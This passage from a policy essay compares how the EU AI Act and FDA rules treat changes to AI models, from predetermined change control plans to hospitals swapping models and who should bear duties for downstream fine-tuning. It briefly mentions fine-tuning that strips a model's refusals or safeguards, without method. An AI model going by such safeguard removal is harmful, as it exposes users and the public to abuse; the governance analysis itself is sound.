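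The Omnibus doesn't define a significant technical modification. If an hour of fine-tuning counts as one, a developer whose image model produces abusive images only after fine-tuning has a good defence. If it doesn't count, the developer of an open-weight image model may have to release it with safeguards that resist retraining, and such safeguards are still unreliable.

### The FDA's plan for future changes

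US medical-device law gives makers much less freedom to change a product first and take responsibility afterwards. A maker generally needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a device that carries significant risk, and needs new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for makers of AI products, who may want to retrain them several times a year.

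Congress addressed the problem in December 2022 by adding a section on predetermined change control plans to the main law on medical devices, as the FDA's *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* (2024) explains. In such a plan, a maker tells the FDA in advance how it wants to change the product. For AI products, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan include the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan with the application to sell the device.

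Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make the listed changes without a new application for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) point out that the maker must carry them out exactly as the plan describes. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

A hypothetical product flags suspected bleeding on brain scans. Its maker plans to retrain the model twice a year to handle new brands of scanner, and promises to test each version on 2,000 scans new to the model, 400 with bleeding and 1,600 without. A new version must find at least 92% of the bleeds and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the other scans.

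The next version finds 380 of the 400 bleeds, or 95%, but wrongly flags 192 of the other 1,600 scans, or 12%. It fails the test, so the maker can't release it under the plan, even though some doctors might prefer it because it misses fewer bleeds. The maker can retrain the model again or apply to the FDA with evidence that the extra false alarms are worth it. Fixing the limits in advance prevents the maker from adjusting them to suit a disappointing result.

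### When the hospital wants a different model

A hospital that uses this product may want to replace the model, perhaps because an open-weight model works better on its patients or can run without sending scans to the maker's servers. The change control plan covers only changes the maker described and tested, so it doesn't help the hospital.

The hospital's best option is to ask the maker to support the new model. The maker could test it and apply to the FDA, or include a specific replacement in a future plan. A plan that let every hospital choose any model would be hard to authorise, because neither the maker nor the FDA could know in advance which models to assess.

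If the hospital makes the change itself, it no longer has the product that the FDA authorised. Under FDA rules, anyone who significantly changes a finished device's performance or safety specifications can become a remanufacturer and take on many of a manufacturer's duties. It is less clear how far the FDA would apply this to a hospital that changes software only for its own patients. Either way, the hospital would struggle to explain to an injured patient why it had replaced a tested model with an untested one.

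In the EU, the same hospital would probably become a provider under Article 25 once the rules for regulated products start:

| Change to the brain-scan product | EU AI Act, from August 2028 | FDA |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrains the model as planned | Not a substantial modification | No new application |
| The maker replaces the model without having planned it | New assessment if the modification is substantial | Probably a new application |
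| The hospital replaces the model itself | The hospital probably becomes the provider and needs a new assessment | The authorisation doesn't cover the changed product |

The two regimes treat the maker similarly, since both let it plan changes in advance, but they differ more in how they treat the hospital. Under the AI Act, the hospital can take over responsibility for the changed product and ask the original maker for documents and technical access. The FDA ties its permission to a particular product and plan, which gives the hospital no such claim on the maker.

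In practice, few hospitals could use the extra freedom in the EU, because a hospital that became a provider would need to document the system, manage its risks, have it assessed before use and monitor it afterwards. The EU's separate medical-device law already puts a manufacturer's duties on some of those who modify devices, so a hospital can't avoid such duties by changing the model before August 2028.

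Both regimes should prevent most careless model replacements, because a hospital has managers, insurers and inspectors and can't easily hide what software it uses. But this caution may harm patients if the approved model works badly for people like them and the maker has no commercial reason to improve it.

### Whom to regulate

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examine whether to regulate the original developers of AI models or the downstream developers who modify them.

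Direct duties on downstream developers would let a regulator act against whoever made a model more dangerous. Well-meaning companies would also know what to check. But downstream developers are numerous and range from individuals to multinationals. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure service for OpenAI models, which allows fine-tuning, grew from about 1,000 to more than 18,000 during 2023. A small company might leave the market because of the cost of complying, or ignore the rules because it doesn't expect anyone to check. Even a company that wants to comply may not know enough about the original model to notice that it has weakened a safeguard.

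A government could instead make the original developer responsible for foreseeable modifications. There are fewer original developers than modifiers, and most have more money and expertise. They could check customers' identities, monitor hosted fine-tuning, and test what happens when others fine-tune their models. But a developer that may be punished for its customers' changes has a reason to forbid changes altogether, or to monitor customers much more closely. Williams and colleagues warn that this could stifle innovation and give large developers still more power. Many of these duties would also be impractical for open-weight models.

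Holding only the original developer responsible would also leave a loophole. A company forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to do the same training as a downstream developer.

Governments could also rely on voluntary guidance, or clarify how courts should apply ordinary negligence law. Guidance is easy to introduce and can serve as a trial for later rules, but people can ignore it. Lawsuits deal only with harm that has already happened, so they avoid imposing burdens for speculative risks. However, they would be a poor remedy for a catastrophe, and a victim would struggle to prove that a particular modification caused the harm because the developers have most of the evidence.

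Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, but legal duties only for original developers at first. They say governments should watch for harm from modified models before regulating downstream developers. They found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, though this may be because reports of misuse rarely say whether someone had modified the model.

One proposal is that, if duties for downstream developers become necessary, they should apply only to people who modify an already regulated model. The duties would cover anyone who knowingly makes a significant change to the model's safeguards, or who has another reason to think their change could create an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register with a regulator and show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had reduced it, perhaps by keeping the model in a restricted environment.

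This test suits safeguard removal better than the EU's compute threshold does, because it depends on what the modifier changed. It would cover a security company that trained the refusals out of a model to analyse malware, even if the training took ten minutes. The company could probably satisfy the regulator by keeping the model on an isolated network. The test would be less useful for accidents. A tutoring company that weakened a model's refusals by training on harmless lessons wouldn't have done so knowingly, and might have no reason to suspect a problem unless the original developer had warned it.

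### Private users

Both regimes are much harder to apply to private users. The AI Act doesn't impose a deployer's duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Someone who gives away a model with its refusals removed may not count as a provider, because the Act applies to models supplied in the course of a commercial activity. FDA rules restrain people who make, change or sell medical devices but do little to stop a patient from running a scan through a downloaded model at home.

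A criminal who retrains a model for fraud can still be prosecuted for the fraud. Neither regime is likely to prevent it, since someone planning fraud would have little reason to register the modification. A regulator could more easily find the website that distributes the altered model. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, the provider is the person who uploads a model, not the site that hosts it. Williams and colleagues leave the question of whether such sites need their own rules to future research.
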